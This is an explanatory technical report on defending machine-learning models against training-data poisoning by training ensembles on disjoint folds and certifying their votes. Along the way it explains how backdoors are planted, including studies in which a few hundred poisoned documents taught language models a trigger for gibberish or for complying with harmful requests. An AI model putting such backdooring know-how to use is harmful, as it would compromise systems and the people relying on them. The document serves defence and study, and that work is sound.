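# Training on separate folds of the data as a defence against poisoning

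## Data poisoning and k-fold cross-validation

A machine-learning model learns from examples. A spam filter, for instance, is trained on emails labelled "spam" or "legitimate" until its answers mostly agree with the labels. In data poisoning, an attacker adds bad examples to the training data, or tampers with those already in it, so that the trained model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. One family of defences divides the training data into k parts, called folds, trains several models on different folds and has them vote, in the hope that a few bad examples spoil only a few votes. The division into folds comes from k-fold cross-validation, a routine statistical procedure for measuring how well a model works. Statisticians designed that procedure for data that had not been tampered with, and it is a poor defence by itself.

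In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that control over 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains the mechanism. SpamBayes judges a message by its words, so the attacker sends junk full of words from ordinary correspondence. Once those messages are in the training set as spam, the filter counts the ordinary words as signs of spam. Suppose the training set has 500 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages, and 10 of the spam messages come from the attacker. A word that occurs in five legitimate messages, no genuine spam and all ten of the attacker's messages now points towards spam by two to one. The score of a word that occurs in 200 legitimate messages hardly changes.

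### Who can reach the training data

The attacker in that example needed only an email account. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish outsiders who send samples straight to a system that collects them, such as a chatbot or a spam filter, from outsiders who put corrupted material on the web and wait for a crawler to pick it up. In January 2026, an activist project began asking website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers would collect it, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. The poisoned data was mostly computer code with deliberate logic errors.

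Poisoned data can also come through suppliers. Collecting and labelling data is slow and expensive, so many organisations use data from external sources they cannot vouch for, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. A data vendor can add or rewrite examples before delivery. A hired annotator may have full control over the labels but none over the examples. An insider with write access to the stored dataset can do all of this and also remove examples. In guidance for organisations that use AI, the NSA (2025) and its partner agencies name the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as two of the three main areas of data risk.

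All these people change only the data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker also tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Dividing the data into folds can help only against data poisoning, because an attacker who runs the training can ignore the folds.

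*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the long-held assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which makes large models look safe because even 0.1% of a web-sized training set is an enormous amount of text. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that each taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Gibberish is easy to teach, but the same pattern held when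 the team fine-tuned a model (trained a finished model further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. Attacks are therefore best measured by the number of poisoned examples, and anyone proposing a defence should be able to state how many it withstands.

### Three aims and four kinds of change

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to lower a model's overall accuracy. A poisoned spam filter, for example, can send legitimate mail to the junk folder until people switch the filter off. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning and notes that it usually shows up as a drop in ordinary performance figures.

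A targeted attack changes a model's output on one or a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues built one against the spam filter SpamBayes that kept particular emails from reaching their recipients. An attacker who can guess the wording of a rival firm's offer writes ten junk messages in that wording. After the filter trains on them, the offer looks like spam, while most other mail passes as before.

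A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned examples and shows only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Suppose the ten messages are advertisements that contain the phrase "copper heron" and are labelled "legitimate". No other training message contains the phrase, so the model learns to associate it with legitimate mail. The attacker can then add "copper heron" to any spam so that the model classifies it as legitimate. The best-known early demonstration, from 2017, planted a backdoor in image classifiers in the same way, using a small patch on some of the training pictures as the trigger.

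*SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data, separates these last two aims by whether the attacker has to change the input when the model is in use. A targeted attacker does not, and gets a single wrong answer, while a backdoor attacker has to add a trigger but controls the model's output on every input that contains it. Overall accuracy looks normal in both cases, because one wrong answer barely changes the average and clean test data do not contain the trigger. A defence that only monitors accuracy will therefore miss both.

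The means vary as well as the aims:

- Insertion adds new examples, as when the attacker mails ten messages to a filter that had 990.
- Alteration rewrites the content of existing examples.
- A label flip changes the label of an example and nothing else.
- Deletion removes examples, for instance every complaint about one sender.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) formalises most of this. In its narrower setting, the attacker may change the content of examples by at most ε and their labels by at most ν. Setting ε to zero leaves only label flips, while setting ν to zero leaves clean-label attacks, in which no labels change. In the wider setting, the attacker may replace up to n examples with any others, which amounts to up to n deletions and as many insertions.

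These differences determine what an attacker can do in practice. In NIST's example of malware detection, anyone can submit a file, but antivirus software assigns the label. Someone who can only submit files is limited to clean-label attacks, which typically take more poisoned examples. Label flips are easy to make, but according to NIST, lowering general accuracy with them may take a large share of the data, whereas a few wrong labels can be enough to change the answer to one input. Cinà and colleagues cite work showing that random flips can do far less damage than the most harmful ones, and that finding the most damaging set is computationally intractable, so attackers settle for approximations. Deletion has been studied least, as Fendley and colleagues point out. It also leaves no poisoned examples to find, because the attacker has not inserted, altered or relabelled any of the remaining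 data.

### Five-fold cross-validation, step by step

Cross-validation answers a question that has nothing to do with attackers: how often will this filter be wrong on mail it has never seen? Scoring it on its own training messages gives a flattering answer, since a filter that had simply memorised all 1,000 would score perfectly. Arlot and Celisse (2010), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, trace the recognition of this problem to 1931. The k-fold version dates from 1975, when Seymour Geisser offered it as a cheaper alternative to leaving out one example at a time, which takes as many training runs as there are examples. With k = 5 and the 1,000 messages it goes like this:

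1. Shuffle the messages and divide them into five folds of 200, with each message in exactly one fold.
2. Set fold 1 aside and train a model on the 800 messages in the other four.
3. Run that model on the 200 messages in fold 1 and count its errors.
4. Do the same with fold 2 set aside, then fold 3, and so on, training a new model each time.
5. Average the five error rates.

If the five models make 9, 12, 8, 11 and 10 errors, the total is 50 in 1,000 and the estimated error rate is 5%. In symbols, let $e_i$ be the error on message $i$ made by the one model that did not train on its fold (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one). The estimate is then

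$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i .$$

The other standard use of cross-validation is choosing settings. A developer may be unsure whether the filter should weigh the 15 or the 150 most telling words in a message. The developer runs the whole procedure once for each setting, which takes ten training runs, and keeps the setting with the lower error. Usually the developer then discards the ten models and trains a final one on all 1,000 messages. Arlot and Celisse report that the usual advice is a k between 5 and 10, because larger values add little accuracy to the estimate and require more computation. The error estimate tends to be slightly too high, because each of the ten models trained on 800 messages and the final one trains on 1,000.

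Even without poisoning, a cross-validation result means less than most users suppose. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression the procedure estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets from the same source, rather than the error of the particular model in hand. The usual confidence intervals are also too narrow. In one simulation, with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They attribute this to the use of each example for both training and testing, which makes the errors in different folds depend on one another.

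This theory assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as future mail, but an attacker's messages are not independent and come from a different source. Shuffling spreads the ten poisoned messages over the folds, so each training set contains about eight of them and each test set about two. Suppose two settings do equally well on honest mail, but only one lets the filter learn the "copper heron" backdoor. The backdoored filter agrees with the false labels in the held-out folds, so it scores no errors on the poisoned messages. The sound filter correctly calls those ten advertisements spam, but cross-validation counts them as ten errors, which adds a full percentage point to its measured error rate. Cross-validation therefore selects the setting that allows the backdoor.

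*Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) criticises earlier studies for treating a model's settings as fixed, because poisoned examples influence the choice of settings as well as the model. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) chooses settings on a trusted validation set, a separate batch of examples known to be clean. Such a set helps where one exists, though the paper adds that in the worst case the attacker can see it too and use it to design better poison. Plain cross-validation has no trusted set, so it tests models trained on suspect data against other suspect data.

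### Ensembles, tested defences and certificates

Cross-validation trains five models and keeps only their error counts. An ensemble is a set of models that all stay in use, and it combines their classifications of each new message, most simply by majority vote. If three of five models classify a message as spam, it goes to the junk folder. NIST lists voting among several models as a known mitigation for poisoning. However, voting alone guarantees little, because five models trained on the same 1,000 messages, including the same ten poisoned ones, may all learn the same backdoor.

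One way to find out whether such a defence works is to poison a dataset with known attacks, apply the defence and measure how often the attacks still succeed. But a real defender does not know which attack to expect. *SCR* (2026), a method for detecting backdoor examples, assumes that the defender does not know the type of attack, the trigger, the share of poisoned data or even whether any data is poisoned. An attacker can also study a published defence and design around it. The best-documented cases come from a related field, attacks that alter the inputs to a trained model rather than its training data. NIST describes how one pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting such inputs, and how another team defeated thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each.

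The alternative is a certificate, a proof that a given prediction stays the same under any change of up to a stated number of training examples. A certificate for ten examples covers every possible choice of ten, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it holds even if the attacker fully knows the defence. However, the proof covers only the kinds of change it assumes, so a certificate against ten label flips does not cover ten insertions. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, for example, allows the attacker complete knowledge of the model but assumes that the order of the training examples stays fixed. A certified prediction may also be wrong, because the certificate shows only that it would not change. Guarantees also tend to reduce accuracy, as NIST notes for differential privacy, a way of training that bounds the influence of any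 single example and so gives some protection against poisoning by definition.

For most large models, a proof that traces ten poisoned messages through every step of training is infeasible. A proof about an ensemble's vote can avoid this by treating each model as a black box and considering only which models trained on the poisoned messages. When every model trains on all the data, all of them did. How much damage can a given number of poisoned examples do if the models train on different parts of the data?

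## How many models one poisoned example reaches

The damage depends first on how many models train on each poisoned example. This number is the example's exposure. The two simplest ways of using folds give the lowest and highest exposure.

Suppose a developer keeps the five models from five-fold cross-validation and has them vote. Each model trained on four of the five folds, which this report calls leave-one-fold-out training. If a poisoned message is in fold 3, every model trained on it except the one that held out fold 3. With k folds, one poisoned message reaches k − 1 models, so adding folds increases the proportion of models exposed, from four in five with five folds to nine in ten with ten.

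In disjoint training, each model trains on only one fold, so a poisoned example reaches only one model, however many folds there are. Levine and Feizi (2020) built a defence on this principle in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They contrast it with older ensemble methods in which each model trains on its own random sample of the data, so several models can train on the same poisoned example.

If m poisoned examples are spread evenly over k folds, each fold contains m/k of them. A leave-one-fold-out model therefore trains on m(k − 1)/k poisoned examples, while a disjoint model trains on m/k. For the spam filter, with its 1,000 messages and five folds, the numbers are as follows.

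| | Leave-one-fold-out training | Disjoint training |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in each model's training set | 800 | 200 |
| One poisoned message | reaches 4 models of 5 | reaches 1 model of 5 |
| Ten poisoned messages, spread evenly | 8 in every model's training set | 2 in every model's training set |
| Ten poisoned messages, all in one fold | 10 for four models, none for the fifth | 10 for one model, none for the other four |

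In the third row, ten poisoned messages are enough to reach every model under either scheme, so the number of models reached does not distinguish the schemes. Disjoint training then helps only if two messages are too few to teach a model the backdoor.

### From exposure to votes

A model's answer can change only if its training data changed. In the worst case, every model that trained on a poisoned example switches from the winning answer to the runner-up. Each switch takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which lowers the vote margin by 2, so an example with exposure r can lower the margin by up to 2r. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) refines this count, because a model that had voted for a third answer can lower the margin by only 1, and a model that had already voted for the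 runner-up cannot lower it at all.

A vote with margin V is therefore safe against one inserted or removed example if

$$V > 2r .$$

The margin can never exceed k, the number of models. Under leave-one-fold-out training r is k − 1, so even a unanimous vote would be safe only if k > 2(k − 1), which is false for every k of 2 or more. With five models, one poisoned message could turn a 5–0 vote into a 1–4 defeat. Counting votes therefore can't certify any result under leave-one-fold-out training with more than two folds. Under disjoint training, the same message could turn 5–0 into 4–1 at worst, and a second could make it 3–2. A formal certificate rests on this kind of count, which here shows that an attacker needs a third poisoned message to win.

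With two folds the schemes are the same, since setting aside one fold leaves one to train on. A single poisoned example can then turn a 2–0 vote into a 1–1 tie, and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule.

This is the worst case. One odd message will seldom change the answers of four spam filters, so the leave-one-fold-out ensemble's answer would usually stay the same, though the vote count does not guarantee this.

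Whether a poisoned example reaches only one model also depends on how the developer assigns examples to folds. Levine and Feizi compute the fold from each example's content, using a hash function (a fixed rule that turns any data into a number). If the developer instead shuffled the list and cut it into five, one inserted example could push many others into different folds and so change every model. Even with a hash, an attacker who rewrites an example may move it to another fold. Levine and Feizi count this as one removal plus one insertion, which can change two models.

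After cross-validation, developers usually train a single final model on all the data. This model offers even less protection than the leave-one-fold-out ensemble, because it trains on all ten poisoned messages instead of eight and no other models can outvote it.

### The poison threshold

Vote counting assumes that one poisoned example is enough to take over a model. Real attacks usually need more. The poison threshold, T, is the number (or share) of poisoned examples that a model must train on before the attack works. For the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, T was somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at every model size tested.

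In a comparison directly relevant to folds, they trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text for their size, as well as the usual amount, with the poisoned documents scattered at random. They ran every combination of model, data size and poison count three times. To test for the backdoor, they appended the trigger to 300 passages and measured the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable the model's continuation was. A rise of 50 meant visibly garbled text, and 250 poisoned documents produced a rise of more than 200. Halving or doubling the amount of text made little difference.

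The fine-tuning experiments covered a wider range of dataset sizes. When the team trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to similar runs on Meta's Llama 3.1 implies that making the dataset 100 times larger raises the required number by only three or four examples.

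The figures below illustrate what a threshold of 250 poisoned documents would mean for an ensemble of ten models. They are arithmetic rather than experimental results, and they assume that a model does what the attacker wants once it has trained on 250 poisoned documents and answers correctly otherwise.

| Training scheme | Poisoned documents needed |
|---|---|
| One model on all the data | 250 |
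| Leave-one-fold-out, documents fall at random | about 278 |
| Disjoint, attacker chooses the folds | 1,500 |
| Disjoint, documents fall at random | about 2,500 |

If 278 poisoned documents are spread evenly over the ten folds, each leave-one-fold-out model trains on nine tenths of them, or about 250. An attacker who could choose the folds would need only 250 documents, because putting them all in one fold reaches nine models. With disjoint training, where each model trains on a single fold, that attacker would need to win six of the ten votes by placing 250 documents in each of six folds, for a total of 1,500. Documents that fall at random also land in the four folds the attacker doesn't need. All ten folds fill at about the same rate, so few models reach 250 before the total nears 2,500.

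Suppose an attacker needs T poisoned documents in a model's training data to compromise it, and the documents are placed at random among k folds. Compromising every model then takes kT/(k − 1) documents if each model trains on all but one fold, and kT, or k − 1 times as many, if each trains on a single separate fold. With ten folds, an attacker with 1,000 documents would get about 900 into each leave-one-fold-out model and control all ten models' votes. With disjoint training, each model would receive only about 100, the number that failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

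### If the threshold is a share

The gain disappears if T is a percentage of the training set. Suppose the attack on the spam filter works once 1% of a model's messages are poisoned. A single model has 10 poisoned messages in 1,000, a leave-one-fold-out model has 8 in 800 and a disjoint model has 2 in 200. All three are 1% poisoned, because a random split removes clean and poisoned messages in the same proportion. An attacker who could choose the folds would need only six poisoned messages, rather than 10, because two in each of three folds would win the vote among five disjoint models.

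Attacks on a model's general quality seem to follow the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with varying proportions of corrupted text and compared each with a clean model of the same design. They measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text and found that it followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

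where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants. A random split leaves ε as it was in every fold. The constants themselves drift with the size of the model and the length of training, so fold models might suffer somewhat more or less than a single large one. But the split dilutes nothing, and if every model has become worse in the same way, a vote has few sound models to draw on.

This difference between kinds of attack is plausible. To plant a backdoor, the attacker has to teach the model a rule about inputs that contain a trigger, and clean examples do little to contradict that rule because they lack the trigger. Corrupted text that lowers general quality affects behaviour that clean text also trains, so the clean text can counteract it.

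### Does the threshold stay fixed when the training set shrinks?

The calculation with 250 documents assumes that T stays the same when a model trains on a tenth of the data. If T shrank in proportion to the fold, it would be a fixed share of the training data rather than a fixed number of documents. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested disjoint training on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack put a black square in the middle of some training images and changed their labels to one chosen class. It counted as successful if adding the square to a test image changed the predicted class to the chosen one.

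When the square was a single pixel and 1,281 training images carried it, the attack succeeded 67% of the time against one model trained on all the data. It succeeded 15% of the time against three models trained on separate folds, and 0.35% against sixteen. The poisoned share stayed at about 0.1%, so the success rate would not have changed if it depended only on whether that share passed a fixed threshold. Wang and Feizi use the term "poisoning overfitting" for this effect, in which an attack with the same poisoned share weakens as the training set shrinks.

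Their results also allow a rough check on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images each model receives rather than their share of its training data. Each model receives 427 poisoned images when 1,281 are divided among three models or 3,843 among nine. The poisoned share is three times as high with nine models, yet the success rates are close, at 15% and 17%. The match may be partly luck, since the two ensembles also differ in the number of voters and the size of each model.

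A more conspicuous trigger almost erased the benefit. With a square of 16 by 16 pixels, a sixteenth of the picture, 1,281 poisoned images succeeded 99% of the time against both one model and sixteen. Each of the sixteen had about 80 poisoned images, evidently far above the threshold for such a visible pattern. With only 32 poisoned images, or about two per model, the split reduced the success rate from 70% to 23%. Even that remaining success means that T can be very small. The protection therefore depends on the attack as much as on the number of folds.

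*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives how much stronger a trigger must be when the poisoned share is smaller, using a simplified network. If the network's internal features stay fixed during training, a share 100 times smaller requires a trigger 10 times as strong. If the features adapt to the data, as they do in modern networks, the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong, because the required strength grows with the fourth root of the dilution instead of the square root. This would help to explain why extra clean data offers so little protection. However, the theory assumes unlimited data, so the number of poisoned examples does not appear in it, and a random split would make no difference. The drop that Wang and Feizi measured must come from something the theory leaves out, most likely the difficulty of learning a faint pattern from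 few examples.

A smaller training set can also weaken an attack by removing clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and a user called Michael requested all of them. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time. They argue that without the ordinary lists, the model has no reason to connect German with the name "Michael" rather than with the task of listing numbers.

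They sketch this in a formula for the strength L of the learned backdoor, where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)} .$$

Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, while a and c describe how hard it is for training to attribute the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative constants (a = 50, c = 1,500) and q = 1, the full dataset gives L = 0.76. Under a random split into ten folds, L would be 0.74 for a leave-one-fold-out model and 0.24 for a disjoint model. The poisoned share is the same in all three cases. The formula is a simplified hypothesis, but it agrees with the team's finding that the same poisoned share can work in a large training set and fail in a small one.

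Some evidence suggests that the share of poisoned examples matters, not just their number. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of human preference data (the comparisons between answers that developers use to train chatbots) failed to plant a general-purpose backdoor. They also found that more clean data weakened their own attack when the poisoned share was very low.

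The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on training settings. In Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiments, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the team lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model. A developer who raises the learning rate so that a fold model learns more from its smaller share of the data may therefore also reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. Repeated passes over a small fold could have a similar effect. The fine-tuning runs went through the data only once, so they don't show whether 25 poisoned examples seen ten times each can be as effective as 250 seen once.

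If T does stay roughly fixed, training on disjoint folds makes the ensemble's tolerance for poisoned documents grow in proportion to the dataset. Suppose each fold holds a million documents and T is 250. With ten million documents there are ten folds, and a random attack needs about 2,500 poisoned documents. With a hundred million there are a hundred folds, and the attack needs about 25,000. A single model trained on all the data could be compromised with 250 in both cases.

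Proportional growth may be the best that any defence can achieve. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence with N training examples can withstand more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that above that level, any sample large enough to learn from probably contains some poison. They prove this for several simple kinds of classification problem, but not in general. They assume an unusually strong attacker, who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as insert them.

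### The cost of training

Disjoint training also takes less compute. Each of its k models trains on N/k examples, so one pass by all of them uses every example once. In leave-one-fold-out training, each model trains on N(k − 1)/k examples, which adds up to k − 1 passes over the dataset. For the spam filter, disjoint training processes 1,000 messages, while leave-one-fold-out training processes 4,000, plus another 1,000 for the usual final refit.

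Disjoint training can take less time than training a single model, because a model that learns from less data can be smaller. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network's layers by the square root of k, which cuts the computation per example by roughly a factor of k. Their single model took 5.3 hours to train, and all sixteen fold models together took 2.9 hours. The ensemble was slower at classifying images, because every new image has to pass through all sixteen networks. It took 78 seconds to classify 50,000 images, while the single model took 14 seconds.

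## Combining the predictions by vote, and what the vote guarantees

In disjoint training, a poisoned example reaches one model and can therefore change one vote. To turn this into a proof, a developer has to make sure that the example cannot influence the other models by some indirect route. Levine and Feizi designed their method, Deep Partition Aggregation, to rule such routes out. For a spam filter with 50 folds, it works as follows:

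1. Compute a number from each training message alone, for instance by adding up the codes of its characters. The remainder after division by 50 is the message's fold, so a message whose characters add up to 12,345 goes to fold 45.
2. Put the messages in each fold into a fixed order and train one model per fold. Use the fold's number as the seed, the value from which the computer generates the "random" choices in training.
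3. Run all 50 models on each new message and return the class with the most votes, even if it has fewer than half of them.
4. If two classes tie, return the one with the lower index, meaning the one that comes first in a list fixed in advance.

### Keeping the folds independent

The hash in step 1 can be very simple. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values. Any fixed rule will do if it depends only on the example itself, not on its position in the file or the number of examples, although a good rule also makes the folds roughly equal in size. Copies of a message have the same hash, so a hundred copies of one poisoned message all land in the same fold.

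The hash does not have to be secret. An attacker who knows the rule can alter a few characters to steer each poisoned message into a chosen fold, but the proof already assumes the worst possible placement. Steering can weaken only protection beyond what the proof guarantees, as in the earlier arithmetic with a poison threshold of 250.

Unlike the theory of cross-validation, this method does not assume that examples are independent. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, extended it to networks of linked items, in which an attacker may add or remove links. They assume that the items' features are clean, and assign each link to a fold by hashing the features of the two items it joins. A hash may therefore use the example itself and trusted information, but nothing else that an attacker could have changed.

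The fixed order and the seeds in step 2 make training repeatable. A neural network usually starts from random values and processes its examples in random order, so two runs on the same fold can produce models that disagree about some inputs. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that the ensemble's answer could then change between runs without any attack. The proof needs every untouched fold to cast the same vote as before, which holds only if the same fold always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi gave each fold a different seed because models with a shared seed tended to make the same mistakes, which a vote cannot correct.

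Randomness that the attacker cannot predict can protect a model in another way. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) analyses a single model trained on a small random sample of the data. If an attacker has replaced 100 examples in a million, a random sample of 100 has at most a 1% chance of containing any of them. However, this method gives no certificate for a particular answer, and an attacker who learns the random seed can poison exactly the examples the model will use.

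Shared data preparation can undo the separation between folds. Levine and Feizi found that some image-classification code they had adopted rescaled pixel values using constants computed from the whole training set, even when a model trained on only one fold. One inserted image would have slightly changed the input to every model. They fixed this by computing the constants within each fold. A spam filter has the same weakness if its 50 models share a list of informative words chosen using all the messages.

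The proof also assumes that the training procedure is fixed. It fails if the developer chooses the training settings by cross-validation on the whole dataset, because poisoned examples can then affect all 50 models through that choice. The developer can avoid this by fixing the settings in advance, or by choosing them separately within each fold or on trusted data.

### The certificate and its proof

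For an input $x$, let $c$ be the winning class and $n_c$ its number of votes, and let $c'$ stand for any other class. Levine and Feizi prove that the answer stays the same under any change of up to

$$\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

training examples. The brackets without tops mean rounding down. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class has the lower index, and would therefore win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Apart from this correction, the certificate is half the vote margin, rounded down.

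Suppose that 50 models sort a message into one of three classes, and the votes are 32, 12 and 6, a margin of 20. If the winner has a lower index than the runner-up, the certificate is 10, because ten switched votes produce a 22–22 tie, which goes to the class with the lower index. If the runner-up has the lower index, it would win that tie, so the certificate is ⌊(32 − 13)/2⌋ = 9. The third class does not affect the certificate, because at least 13 votes would have to switch for it to tie with the winner.

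The proof compares the original training set with any other set that differs from it by m insertions and deletions, where m is at most ρ(x):

1. Each inserted or deleted example belongs to one fold, so at most m folds differ between the two sets.
2. Folds that do not differ produce identical models, so at most m votes differ.
3. The winner therefore keeps at least $n_c - m$ votes, and no rival has more than $n_{c'} + m$.
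4. The winner stays ahead, or wins the tie, if $n_c - m \ge n_{c'} + m + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ for every rival. This is the same as $2m \le n_c - n_{c'} - \mathbb{1}[c' < c]$, which is true whenever m is at most ρ(x).

The argument does not depend on what the poisoned examples contain or how the models learn. A large certificate needs many folds. With 50 models, for example, even a unanimous vote has a certificate of at most 25, because 25 switched votes produce a tie.

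The certificate counts insertions and deletions, so altering an example counts as two changes. Flipping a label also counts as two if the hash uses the label. If it doesn't, as with Levine and Feizi's sum of pixel values, the example stays in its fold and the flip changes only one model. The table shows how much of each kind of attack a certificate of 10 covers.

| Kind of change | Folds it can affect | Number covered by a certificate of 10 |
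|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 10 |
| Deletion | 1 | 10 |
| Alteration of the content | 2 | 5 |
| Label flip, if the hash uses the label | 2 | 5 |
| Label flip, if the hash ignores the label | 1 | 10 |

An attacker can also mix these. Four insertions and three alterations, for example, add up to ten changes.

If an attacker can change only labels, the examples themselves can be trusted, so Levine and Feizi let every model learn general features from all of them while using only the labels in its own fold. They can also sort the unlabelled examples and assign them to folds in turn, which makes the folds equal in size. This would be unsafe if the attacker could insert examples, since one insertion could move every later example to a different fold.

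The value of a certificate can differ by one depending on how it is defined. *Run-Off Election* (2023), which adds a second round of voting, defines it as a lower bound on the number of changes an attacker needs to alter the answer. Under this definition, a vote that withstands 10 changes has a certificate of 11.

### Stable answers can be wrong

If 45 of 50 spam filters misclassify a new kind of scam as legitimate, the wrong answer still has a certificate of about 20. As Gao and colleagues note, we usually cannot know with full confidence which of a learning method's answers are right, so known methods certify right and wrong answers alike. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that an ensemble both classifies correctly and certifies against an attack of a given size. They can measure it only on inputs whose correct answers they know.

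The theorem also does not guarantee large vote margins. If the models disagree on most messages, most certificates will be close to zero. Gao and colleagues studied when useful certificates can be guaranteed for problems that some method can learn to any desired accuracy from enough clean data. They prove that if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the dataset, a majority vote among models trained on separate parts of the data can eventually give correct, certified answers on nearly all inputs.

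A numerical example shows why this is plausible. Suppose the attacker can replace 1,000 examples in a dataset of one million, which the developer splits into 10,000 folds, and 10,000 examples in a dataset of 100 million, split into 100,000 folds. Each replacement can affect two folds, so the attacker can reach at most a fifth of the folds in both cases. But each fold of the larger dataset has 1,000 examples instead of 100, so the models trained on them are likely to be more accurate and to agree more often. If the attacker could always replace a fixed share of the data, larger folds would also contain more poisoned examples. Gao and colleagues prove that no method can succeed in general in that case, even when a simple linear rule separates the classes perfectly.

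### Data that are already poisoned

A developer usually computes certificates from a dataset that may already contain poisoned examples. The certificates are still valid, because the theorem applies to whatever dataset the models trained on and covers every other dataset within the certified distance. If an answer has a certificate of 10 and the developer's dataset contains at most ten inserted messages, the clean dataset is within that distance, so models trained on it would have given the same answer.

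Suppose an attacker has inserted ten advertisements containing the trigger "copper heron", each labelled "legitimate" and each in a different fold. With clean data, the models would have voted 46–4 to classify a scam containing the phrase as spam, but ten of them have learned the backdoor, so the vote is 36–14. The certificate computed from these votes is at least 10, however ties are broken. Anyone confident that the attacker inserted no more than ten messages can therefore conclude that the backdoor has not changed the answer.

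Poisoned votes can give a wrong answer a certificate, but they cannot make the certificate false. Suppose that clean data would have given a close vote of 27–23 for spam, and the same ten models switch. The scam then passes as legitimate by 33–17, with a certificate of 8, or 7 if a tie would go to spam. The certificate is true because the clean dataset is ten changes away, which is outside its range. In general, an attacker who has changed an answer with m insertions or deletions cannot leave it with a certificate of m or more, because that certificate would cover the clean dataset, whose answer would then have to be the same.

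The developer still has to judge how many poisoned examples the dataset might contain, since this cannot be determined from the votes. The certificate also applies only to the exact input for which the developer computed it, so the ensemble has to count the votes again for each message. A certificate for a scam without "copper heron" does not cover the same scam with the phrase added, because the models may vote differently on the new text.

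### One poisoned dataset and many inputs

Because each input has its own certificate, an attacker may use all ten changes to attack a single message. Levine and Feizi calculate certified accuracy as if the attacker could choose a different set of ten changes for each test message. A real attacker has to use the same ten changes against all the messages, because the models train on one dataset.

The difference can be large when many votes are close. Suppose that five models vote on three messages, and each message goes to the junk folder by 3–2. Models 1, 2 and 3 vote "spam" on message A, models 3, 4 and 5 on message B, and models 1, 2 and 4 on message C. Each certificate is zero, because one switched vote would change the result. Taken separately, the certificates therefore guarantee none of the three results against one inserted example. But that example can affect only one model, and no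 model voted "spam" on all three messages, so at least one message must stay in the junk folder.

Chen and colleagues compute a collective certificate, which is an upper bound on the total number of answers that one poisoned dataset can change. Finding the exact bound is computationally hard, because it requires finding the most damaging combination of folds for the whole test set. They divide the test inputs into batches, solve the problem for each batch and add up the results. The sum is a valid but cautious bound. Batches of a single input give the ordinary certificates. Wang and colleagues define a similar version of certified accuracy, in which the attacker must choose one set of folds to poison for the entire test set.

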